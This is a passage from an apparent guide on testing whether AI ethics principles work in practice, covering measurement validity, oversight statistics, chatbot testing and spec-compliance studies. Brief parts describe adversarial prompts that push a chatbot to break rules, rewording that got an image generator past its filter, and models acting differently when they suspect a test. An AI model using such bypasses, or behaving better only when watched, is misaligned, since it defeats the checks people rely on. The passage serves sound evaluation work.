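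The same difficulty arises in *Responsible Institutional Analytics* (2026), a study of FACTRIA, a framework meant to help people interpret an institution's data responsibly. Participants read about the framework for five minutes, then interpreted two cases on a dashboard while thinking aloud. They had a chatbot built around the framework for only one of the cases. The researchers did not vary the order across participants, so anyone who did better in the later session may simply have had more practice. Giving half the participants the chatbot first would have balanced out the effect of practice. Because everyone read about the framework at the start, the study can show at most what the chatbot adds to that reading.

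Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, studied what happens when teams must use a framework. Five teams of four or five undergraduates at a Finnish university had to design a prototype of a futuristic product. Their course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through a dilemma and justifying the decision.

The students disliked the method. They cared more about whether their product would be useful, and they doubted the documents they had to write would help anyone. But the method left a record of what each team had decided and why, and Vakkuri and colleagues report that it prompted students to reflect on their responsibility. It did not settle who would be accountable for the product. Some teams said nobody needed to be, since it was only a prototype, and others passed the responsibility to the user.

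Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers act more responsibly, even when they use it unwillingly. The study doesn't establish this, because it had no comparison group and students who have to write about ethics for a course will produce documents about ethics. A more solid result is that the teams left a paper trail, which is useful for later audits. It shows that they followed the procedure, but not that their products were any better. Vakkuri and colleagues also expect the effect to disappear once the outside pressure does, which is plausible given how little the students valued the exercise, but five course projects are too few to establish it.

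### Telling managers about regulation

Companies may take more notice of a principle when there is a law behind it. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested this in a randomised online survey of more than a thousand managers in the United States. The researchers' own summary, Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, describes four notices, which they compared with a control group:

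- a possible general law on AI, along the lines of the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act
- regulation by the agency responsible for the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare
- a reminder that existing law, including negligence and civil rights law, already covers AI
- data privacy law like California's

The managers then rated the importance of five ethical issues and said how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year, from none to ten or more. All four notices raised the managers' ratings for safety, but none raised those for layoffs and other labour issues. Ratings for privacy, bias and transparency also rose, but not significantly for every notice.

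All four notices also reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI, from an average of about 3.4 across the sample. Most of the notices led managers to shift two or three percentage points of an imaginary AI budget into developing a strategy, largely from training staff and buying software. A hospital or bank might respond to a new rule by planning more carefully but spending less on teaching employees to use AI well, which could work against the rule's purpose.

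These effects are clearer than any the codes produced, but the two kinds of experiment measured different things. Managers who have just read about AI regulation can easily guess that safety is the important-sounding answer, and they can give it without changing what they do. The reduced plans for AI are harder to explain this way. They suggest that managers saw the rules as a cost or a risk, but a company can use AI in fewer processes without using it more ethically. To find out whether law works better than a voluntary code, researchers would have to give both to similar managers and compare the same decisions. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it asked about machine learning, computer vision and language processing in general.

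### From vignettes to conduct at work

Every vignette experiment described here measures what people say or choose in an artificial situation. McNamara and colleagues would have preferred to study real cases, but the people they interviewed while preparing their study either couldn't recall ethical decisions at work or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. The researchers therefore measured intentions, as is common in business ethics research.

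A vignette also presents participants with an explicit dilemma and two options. At work, noticing the problem may be the hardest part. For example, a developer who copies customer records into a test database may see this as a routine task. People who do notice a problem usually have more than two options, such as asking a colleague or quietly delaying.

A vignette also doesn't involve a boss or a deadline. Volkswagen's engineers knew without a code that something was wrong with the cheating software, and they raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. A code might have helped if it had given them a safe way to report the software, but a questionnaire about personal choices can't test that.

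These weaknesses could bias the results in either direction. Participants read the code just before deciding, which makes it look more effective, but a real code can affect behaviour in ways a fictional one can't. A manager can check whether staff followed it, an employee can cite it when refusing an order, and a company can dismiss someone who breaks it. A code that has no effect in a vignette could still change behaviour through enforcement. The vignette results are mainly evidence against the idea that a code's words alone are enough to change behaviour.

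The experiments also provide little evidence about safeguards that control an action directly, such as software that blocks unsigned discharge notes, because these safeguards don't depend on anyone's moral identity.

One result of the 2018 study suggests that knowing about a scandal might influence developers more than a code does. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the questionnaire later asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking developers' decisions to notorious cases could influence those decisions. But the students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Those who follow the news may differ in other ways, and some may have picked the respectable answer because they recognised the case. A proper test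 would tell a random half of participants about a scandal and then give everyone a less obvious version of the same dilemma.

Developers increasingly give coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs, a file of standing instructions, and some of these files include ethical rules. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 such instruction files from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and analysed 702 samples of ethics-related text. They found 30 kinds of ethical consideration, written as concrete rules for the agent. Most were about the developers and others who work on the project, whereas public AI principles aim mainly to protect users and society.

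Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow these rules. Researchers could do so without vignettes by giving the same agent the same real task many times, with and without the rule, and comparing what it does.

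## How to turn a principle into a claim that can be tested

The procedure for making a principle testable has six steps. The rule about AI-drafted discharge notes can illustrate them, with invented figures.

1. Name the guideline. The hospital writes down the exact instruction, that a clinician must review every draft before filing it, and the safeguard, here the side-by-side screen. The result will apply only to this combination.
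2. State who must do what differently. At present, doctors review drafts when they see fit. Under the rule, they must compare every draft with the test results and drug chart and correct any mistakes. If they already do this, the rule has nothing to change.
3. Name the harm or benefit expected. "Safer care" is too vague. The hospital expects fewer patients to come back because of a wrong or missing instruction.
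4. Choose measures for both the behaviour and the outcome. For the behaviour, the hospital doesn't rely on signatures but compares a random sample of drafts and final notes with the patients' records, and counts how many errors doctors corrected. For the outcome, two clinicians who don't know which ward a patient came from judge whether the note caused each return.
5. Fix the population, period and comparison. The hospital includes every adult who leaves one of 20 medical wards over six months. Ten wards follow the rule, while the other ten use the same software and review drafts at their discretion.
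6. State in advance what result would count as failure. About 4 in 100 patients now return because of their note, and the hospital decides that the extra work is worthwhile only if the rule prevents at least one of those four returns. If the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.1 to 0.7 per 100, the rule has failed, even though it probably helps a little. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 2, the study hasn't settled the question.

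The fourth step needs two measures because you can't tell from one alone why a result was disappointing. If doctors correct more errors but just as many patients return, the improved notes have not led to better outcomes. If doctors correct no more errors than before, the hospital still doesn't know whether careful review helps.

The sixth step has to be done before the data is collected. People who have already seen the results can usually find some measure that supports the conclusion they wanted, like the practitioners who picked fairness measures to justify their model.

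The table applies the same steps to five principles. The thresholds are invented. A guideline fails if the whole confidence interval falls short of the guideline's threshold.

| Principle and use | Guideline: who does what | Expected effect | Measures of behaviour and outcome | Population, period, comparison | Smallest gain that avoids failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight: AI advice on drug doses | A pharmacist checks each dose against the patient's record before a nurse gives it | Fewer patients harmed by a wrong dose | Share of unsafe doses the pharmacist rejects; dosing injuries | Hospital inpatients; one year; wards that check only high-risk drugs | One-quarter fewer injuries |
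| Transparency: AI-drafted letters refusing a mortgage | Staff state the actual main reason for the refusal | More applicants can challenge a mistake | Share of letters that give the true reason; share of wrong refusals that applicants get reversed | Refused applicants; six months; branches that send the usual letter | 10 percentage points more reversals |
| Fairness: AI-suggested marks for university entrance essays | Examiners mark each essay before they see the AI's mark | Smaller penalty for second-language writers whose work is equally good | Share of essays marked in that order; gap between final marks and an expert panel's marks, by language group | One year's applicants; examiners who see the AI's mark first | Gap narrows by 2 marks in 100 |
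| Privacy: an outside chatbot that summarises patients' files | Staff remove names and other identifying details first | Fewer patients identifiable to the supplier | Share of files properly cleaned; number of patients an independent tester can identify | Clinic patients; three months; clinics with only a general privacy policy | Half as many identifiable patients |
| Benefit: an AI tutor for a school-leaving exam | Teachers set the tutor to give hints before answers | Students learn more | Share of sessions with the setting on; exam marks without AI | Final-year classes; one school year; classes with the tutor's normal settings | 3 marks in 100 |

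Each row is based on one interpretation of its principle. The test in the fairness row is whether equally good essays get equal marks, and a test based on another definition of fairness could give the opposite result.

### Whether a measure captures the value

Researchers can't observe fairness or safety directly the way they can observe a person's height. They have to infer such qualities, called constructs, from things they can observe. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure.

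*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to debates about fair software. One of its examples is software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It was meant to find those with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predicted care costs instead. Costs also depend on access to care, so a sick person who rarely sees a doctor can have low costs and therefore seem healthy. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Cost was too narrow a measure because it covered only the needs that the health system had already paid to treat.

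Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Suppose a hospital wants to use expert ratings of AI-drafted notes as a measure of their safety. It would ask about:

- face validity: do the ratings look plausible to clinicians?
- content validity: do they cover everything that makes a note safe, including what it leaves out?
- convergent validity: do they agree with an established measure, such as a pharmacist's count of drug errors?
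- discriminant validity: do they also reflect something else, such as length or style?
- predictive validity: do patients with low-rated notes return to hospital more often?
- hypothesis validity: do the ratings support what clinicians already know, for instance that notes get worse on overcrowded wards?
- consequential validity: what happens once the hospital relies on the ratings?

A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Reliability isn't enough, though, since a measure such as care costs could be wrong in the same way every year.

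Discriminant validity matters especially for generative AI because fluent text can score well whatever its content. A bank that asks raters to score its refusal letters for transparency can check for this by preparing four versions of each letter, polished and clumsy, each with the true reason and with a false one. Suppose the polished letters average 9 out of 10 with the true reason and 8 with a false one, while the clumsy letters average 6 and 5. Polish adds three points and a true reason adds only one, so the score mostly measures writing quality. The bank could have raters separately score whether the stated reason matches the loan file.

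*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out four levels for turning a value into a number. The background concept is the broad idea, with all its competing meanings. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things people can observe. The instruments are the tools and instructions for applying that definition, such as scoring rules, and the measurements are the results.

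For a privacy test, the broad idea might be that a model shouldn't reveal what it learnt from private records. The definition might cover only passages that the model repeats almost word for word from its training data. The instrument then needs a cut-off, and Wallach and colleagues ask whether it should be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50. With a 50-token cut-off, a model could pass the test even if it reveals a patient's name and diagnosis in six words. A lower cut-off would help, but no cut-off would detect a paraphrase of the record, because the definition is too narrow to include paraphrases. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, which makes it hard to tell exactly what they have measured.

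Published tests of LLMs support this criticism. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading AI conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covers work up to 2024 and focuses more on what models can do than on how they affect people, but a hospital or bank that uses an existing benchmark may inherit its weaknesses.

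Judges can disagree about scores even when the definition is clear. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) wrote a detailed definition of deception in conversation, ran 120 test conversations with each of three LLMs, and used the same three LLMs to judge the transcripts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, 82% of GPT-5.5's conversations were free of deception, against 64% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.7 judging the same conversations, Opus 4.7 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 80%, so a buyer's choice of product could depend on the judge. The two judges' overall rates for GPT-5.5 were only two points apart, yet they disagreed about 26 of its 120 conversations. Fixing the judge in advance prevents people from picking whichever one gives the result they want, but it doesn't make that judge's scores correct. It is safer to repeat the scoring with other judges, including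 human experts, and to treat the comparison as undecided if the winner changes.

### What "a human reviewed it" leaves out

Many organisations measure human oversight by recording that someone approved each output. Suppose an LLM recommends 100 drug doses, 10 of them unsafe, and a pharmacist reviews all 100.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
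| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The pharmacist catches 6 of the 10 unsafe recommendations (60%) and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 safe ones (10%). Rejecting the same total of 15 at random would catch 15 × 10/100 = 1.5 unsafe ones on average. The pharmacist catches four times as many, and the probability of catching at least 6 by chance is below one in a thousand.

"A human reviewed it" would be just as true of someone who rejected 15 doses at random, or of someone who approved all 100. The rejection rate doesn't distinguish the pharmacist from the random reviewer, since it is 15% for both. The share of correct decisions is also misleading, because the pharmacist gets 87 right (6 rejections and 81 approvals), while a person who approves everything without reading gets 90 right and lets every unsafe dose through.

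Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly point out that agreement with AI doesn't show whether the advice was good or bad. They consider both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. The pharmacist over-relied on the LLM in four cases and under-relied on it in nine. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of this kind, but 20 used novices, so the studies provide little evidence about experienced professionals.

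The two percentages also help explain why a reviewer misses errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, the ability to tell good output from bad, from response bias, the readiness to report an error. In the standard version of the theory, a pharmacist with the same sensitivity who became suspicious enough to catch 8 of the 10 unsafe doses would also reject about 22 of the safe ones. Telling staff to be more careful may have only this effect, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Catching more errors without more false alarms requires better information, better training or more time.

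To fill in such a table, a hospital needs independent experts to judge the recommendations, including those the pharmacist accepted, because these include the four missed errors. It also needs far more than 10 unsafe cases, because catching 6 out of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the share caught. The hospital can get more cases by planting errors and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the EU's data protection supervisor, includes this method. Planted errors are a good substitute only if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

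The EDPS warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a person to the process doesn't ensure better results. In the US, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The system they used, which was not generative AI, let them do this without opening the patient's file. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna replied that it uses technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, and called a lawsuit over the system "highly questionable". Some of the refusals may have been correct, but a log of the doctors' sign-offs would not show whether they had spent one second or ten minutes on each request.

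Short review times are a useful warning sign, though a slow reviewer can still miss errors. Catching an unsafe dose helps the patient only if the pharmacist replaces it with a safe one in time.

### Who should choose the measures

A company that chooses its own measures can choose ones that make it look good. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which firms publish only their favourable environmental figures. They want evaluators to justify a measure in two stages, first by explaining which interpretation of the value suits the setting, and then by showing that the measure fits that interpretation. In healthcare, for example, fairness might mean equal access to treatment, whereas consistent procedure might matter more in court.

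People affected by a system have the strongest claim to take part in the first stage. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes the choice of values hard for the people it affects to see. Patients, students or borrowers can challenge a definition if it is written in plain language before anyone builds the test. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test for text that demeans social groups. Its designers might list insults and comparisons with animals, and disabled people might point out that calling them "inspirational" is demeaning too.

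Affected people should also have a say in the failure threshold, since a hospital may accept a reduction in injuries that patients consider far too small. But specialists are better placed to build the instrument and work out how many cases it needs. The people affected will not always agree, so the evaluators should publish the definition they chose and the ones they rejected.

### Values that resist measurement

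Some critics doubt that this procedure can work for the values that matter most. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites Norman Campbell's view that people can truly measure only things that can be added together, as lengths can. That would exclude justice, beauty and love, which may matter more than anything that can be measured this way.

A measure can also change what people care about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people with rich and subtle values come to pursue simplified, usually numerical versions of them, such as step counts or grade averages. A school that judges an AI tutor by exam marks may gradually lose interest in whether its students are curious.

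Experience at the drug company AstraZeneca led to a more moderate position. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) warns that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and that checklists tend to turn governance into box-ticking. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), a study of the company's ethics audit, concludes that such measures are mainly useful for prompting ethical discussion and informing design, not for deciding whether a system is "ethical". This is sensible advice about judging a system as a whole, but a hospital can still find out whether a particular rule prevents a particular harm.

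Dignity can be measured only in part. *Analysis of the construct of dignity and content validity* (Albers, Pasman and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes basic dignity, which every human being has and cannot lose, from personal dignity, a sense of worth that illness or poor treatment can damage. No trial could detect a change in basic dignity. A principle based on it sets a limit on how people may treat one another, and testers can look for breaches of that limit without showing that each one made someone worse off.

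Personal dignity is easier to study. Albers and colleagues surveyed people in the Netherlands who had written down their wishes for the end of their lives. They gave 2,537 of them a questionnaire called the Patient Dignity Inventory and asked another 2,404 to describe in their own words what would affect their dignity. Most of the questionnaire's items were relevant, but people answering in their own words also mentioned the ability to communicate and the quality of care, which the questionnaire didn't cover. A hospital that replaced some conversations with a chatbot and relied on this questionnaire could miss harm to patients' dignity in those two areas.

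The survey also found that people differ about what would affect their dignity. Among members of a right-to-die organisation, 73% thought that losing independent control of bodily functions would greatly affect their dignity, compared with 41% of people whose written statement ruled out euthanasia. An average score would hide this difference. Campbell's objection also gives some reason not to add answers about incontinence, loneliness and respect into one total. A hospital can avoid this problem by counting the patients on each ward who report that staff ignored them.

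Interviews can reveal what a questionnaire leaves out and help explain a result. If scores for respect fall after a clinic introduces AI-drafted replies, patients may say the messages are polite but no longer sound like their doctor. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should interview people from the groups with and without the guideline, ask both groups the same opening questions, and include some people who have stopped using the service.

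Complaint records can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. They also help check other measures. If customers often complain about demeaning replies but a test finds none, the test is probably faulty. But the number of complaints is a poor measure by itself because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. A guideline that tells patients how to object could double the number of complaints even as care improves. Evaluators therefore also need to know how easy it is to complain, how often complaints lead to a correction, and whether the same problem comes back.

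## How to test a model or product before people rely on it

Conformity tests usually come first, because they can catch a failure before the system harms anybody. The organisation should test the finished product with the instructions, documents and settings that people will use, since these can change how the underlying model behaves. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer questions from patients who have just gone home could test it with scored questions, paired prompts, adversarial prompts and simulated patients.

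### Scored question sets

The hospital first turns its principle into rules it can check replies against, such as "never tell a patient to change a prescribed dose". It then writes routine and awkward questions for each rule. Some should call for a helpful answer, since otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The hospital chooses the judges and sets the failure threshold before the test begins. It asks each question several times because the replies can vary, and has clinicians check a sample of the judges' marks.

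It should report the results rule by rule. An average of 98% looks good, but not if the other 2% are all overdoses.

If the chatbot answers 500 questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% (3 divided by 500) at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 real conversations could include 600 failures. This calculation is valid only if the questions are a random sample of what patients will ask, which is rarely true of questions that staff make up.

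### Paired prompts

Testers can check for unequal treatment with paired prompts, which differ only in one personal attribute, and compare the replies. The attribute has to be one that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a patient's surname shouldn't change the advice about chest pain, though their sex may rightly change it. Researchers can use the same method with loan applications.

Suppose the hospital writes 200 pairs of messages about worrying symptoms, one with a common English surname and the other with a common Nigerian one. It records whether the chatbot tells the patient to see a doctor that day. The advice matches in 170 pairs. The chatbot sends only the patient with the English surname to a doctor in 22 pairs, and only the patient with the Nigerian surname in 8. If surnames made no difference, the 30 mismatches would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22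 to 8 would happen only about 1.6% of the time. The chatbot is probably treating the two groups differently. Doctors still have to judge which advice was right, because the chatbot may be failing to send patients in one group who need a doctor, or sending patients in the other unnecessarily.

### Adversarial prompts

In adversarial prompting, testers try to make the system break a rule. They might claim that a doctor has already approved a double dose, or hide the request in a story.

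*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tests written rules with four prompts each: a direct request, a request within a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial prompt. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.213 lower on the adversarial prompts than on the direct requests. A test that used only direct requests would have missed this weakness. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did no worse on the adversarial prompts.

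Adversarial tests show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the testers chose the prompts to cause it.

### Simulated users and cases

Some failures appear only over a whole conversation. To test for these, the hospital can write cases with facts that the patient reveals only when asked, have another LLM play the patient, and score the chatbot's final advice. These tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times.

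Systems can do very well on simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. In this system, several AI "doctors" suggest diagnoses and debate them. The system and human doctors each worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. On emergency department cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

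The very hard cases numbered 304, according to 박's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). The report also cites the news site TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. Still, the 47-percentage-point gap is large, and many patients see a generalist first.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Real patients may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question, and their doctors may reject a correct diagnosis. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, on a study with real patients.

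### Generating tests from principles

All these methods depend on someone thinking of good prompts. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes generating prompts systematically from the 17 principles that Corrêa and colleagues collected. For each principle, testers would list the ways a system could breach it. For the principle of avoiding harm, Tan and colleagues use a published classification of 13 categories of harmful content, including insults, scams and misinformation. Software would insert a harmful phrase into a harmless prompt according to a fixed rule, then check that the system gives a warning. Testers wouldn't need to work out the correct reply to every prompt, because the expected result is always a warning.

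Tan and colleagues demonstrate the idea in five small case studies. ChatGPT 3.5 used a violent phrase to name a piece of code without any warning. When they asked it to make the program display the same phrase, it showed a warning but still wrote the code. Microsoft Designer, an image generator, warned about a request for a picture of a father violently hitting a boy, but drew the violence when the prompt said the father hit a ball and then the boy. These examples show that small changes in wording can get past a filter.

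The case studies don't show how often this happens, since each uses only a couple of prompts. Two of them use the same prompt, but Canva's Magic Design made the video in one and gave a policy warning in the other. This may be a mistake in the write-up or normal variation between runs, so testers should repeat every prompt.

Tan and colleagues have proposed but not yet built the collection of harmful phrases, the software that would generate prompts from it, and a measure of how much of each principle the tests cover. Their examples all involve violence or abuse, so they don't show that the method would work for transparency or autonomy, which have no obvious list of forbidden phrases. Expecting a warning every time is also too crude. If a patient told a hospital's chatbot about abuse at home, the chatbot would pass the test by responding with a policy warning, even though the patient needs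 help.

### Developers' own rules

Some AI developers publish principles for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has Claude's Constitution. These are a special case because the developer also trains its models to follow the principles, which makes failures to follow them harder to excuse.

In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company announced that it had reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

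- faithfulness to human intent: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it
- harm minimisation: respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of actions
- honesty and transparency: being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of
- human agency: helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care: paying attention to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work

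OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. The measurements below all cover earlier versions. OpenAI had itself begun collecting prompts to test how well models followed each principle in one of those versions.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set a minimum standard that a company's model should follow the company's own rules, as judged by another copy of that model. They split each company's rules into separate statements, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, and kept 20 per statement. The judge then decided whether each reply complied. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

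These figures aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because some documents are harder to follow than others. Rhodes and Singer tested three models from companies that had written neither the Model Spec nor Claude's Constitution, and all three scored 8 to 12 points higher on the Constitution.

Rhodes and Singer also looked separately at hard constraints, the rules that use words such as "must". GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 replies (36%). The paper's headline figure, 70.7%, is the share of those constraints that GPT-4o broke at least once in four prompts. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only one could be misled. The two Claude models broke Anthropic's hard constraints in 0 of 88 and 3 of 87 replies, but broke OpenAI's in about 19%.

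GPT-4o is 16 months older than the version of the Spec in this test, so Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which came out after that version. On the direct and adversarial prompts, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's hard constraints 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for Anthropic's Claude models.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact failure rates. When Rhodes and Singer had three LLMs judge a sample of the replies, GPT-4o's failure rate on hard constraints ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, but the order of the models hardly changed. The test probably also overstates the failures. It often dropped qualifications from the rules, and it left out 88 rules of a kind that models usually obey, because the researchers couldn't test them without asking for prohibited content.

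This kind of test can only cover rules that a model can obey or break in a single reply or action. According to Rhodes and Singer's panel of LLMs, this applied to 68% of the rules in the two developers' documents but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulations, many of which put the duty on the firm. A bank could therefore break the law even if the model it bought passed every test.

### When the rules conflict

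Sometimes a model fails because the document that describes how it should behave contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Writing it as asked could mislead the board.

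The researchers then had three LLMs judge whether replies from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. If the models give very different replies and all of them break the Spec, there may be no reply that would satisfy it. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the judges found fault with all five models 1.1% of the time. In a sample where the five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found direct contradictions between principles. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the same rules differently. When all five models fail, there is therefore good reason to reread the rules, but the failure doesn't prove that the rules conflict.

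Ahmed and colleagues found a rule that required models both to try to prevent imminent harm and to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models gave instructions for CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths for someone whose heart has stopped), the judges marked the responses as failures, even though the emergency called for CPR. Training a model to pass this test could make it more dangerous.

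The October 2026 Spec updates the chain of command, which explains whose instructions take priority. Conflicts between values are harder to settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The hospital should include difficult cases where values conflict in its own test.

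### When people use the system

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Under the new Spec, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, but they might not do so.

Even a model that behaves as it did in the test may not help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues examined this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published online in *Nature Medicine* on 9 February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might cause the symptoms.

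The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants decided what the patient in a scenario should do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, and later repeated the experiment with LLMs simulating the participants.

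| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant using an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using an LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people without an LLM were just as good at choosing a response and better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

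Information got lost in both directions between participants and the LLMs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The LLMs still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The LLMs could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

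The usual tests did not predict these failures. The LLMs mostly passed a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, yet in several cases an LLM scored above 80% while the people using it were less than 20% accurate. Simulated participants also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and LLM, either all ten simulated participants chose the best response or none did. How hard a scenario was for simulated participants was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people.

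The experiment has limits. Participants were acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own health, and most of the conditions were common ones. Bean and colleagues collected the data in late 2024, so the LLMs they tested are now well out of date. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better too.

The hospital can use the same study design to answer that question for its own chatbot. It could give recent patients written scenarios, randomly assign half to use the chatbot and half to use the existing leaflet and phone line, and compare what they decide to do. Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior researchers, argued in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

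## How to design a live test of a guideline

A live test shows what happens when staff apply a guideline to real patients, students or customers. The comparison group needs the same AI without the guideline. The most common mistake is to compare people who use AI with people who don't, which tests the tool instead of the guideline.

Much of the published advice on trials of AI is about testing tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 recommendations, called guidelines, under five principles. The principles cover whether a study measures what it claims to, whether the treatment caused the difference, whom the result applies to, whether the data are strong enough, and whether other people can check the work. The advice is for trials that measure the effect of having or using AI, so anyone testing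 an ethical guideline has to adapt it by giving AI to both groups. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their framework improves research, and most ethical principles are untested in the same way.

### What to compare

A trial with three groups, or arms, can test both the tool and the guideline. One arm works without AI, one uses the AI alone, and one uses the AI with the guideline. For example, a hospital could test an LLM that recommends drug doses, with a guideline that a pharmacist must check each dose. The table shows two possible results.

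| Patients harmed | No AI | AI | AI with the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Result B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

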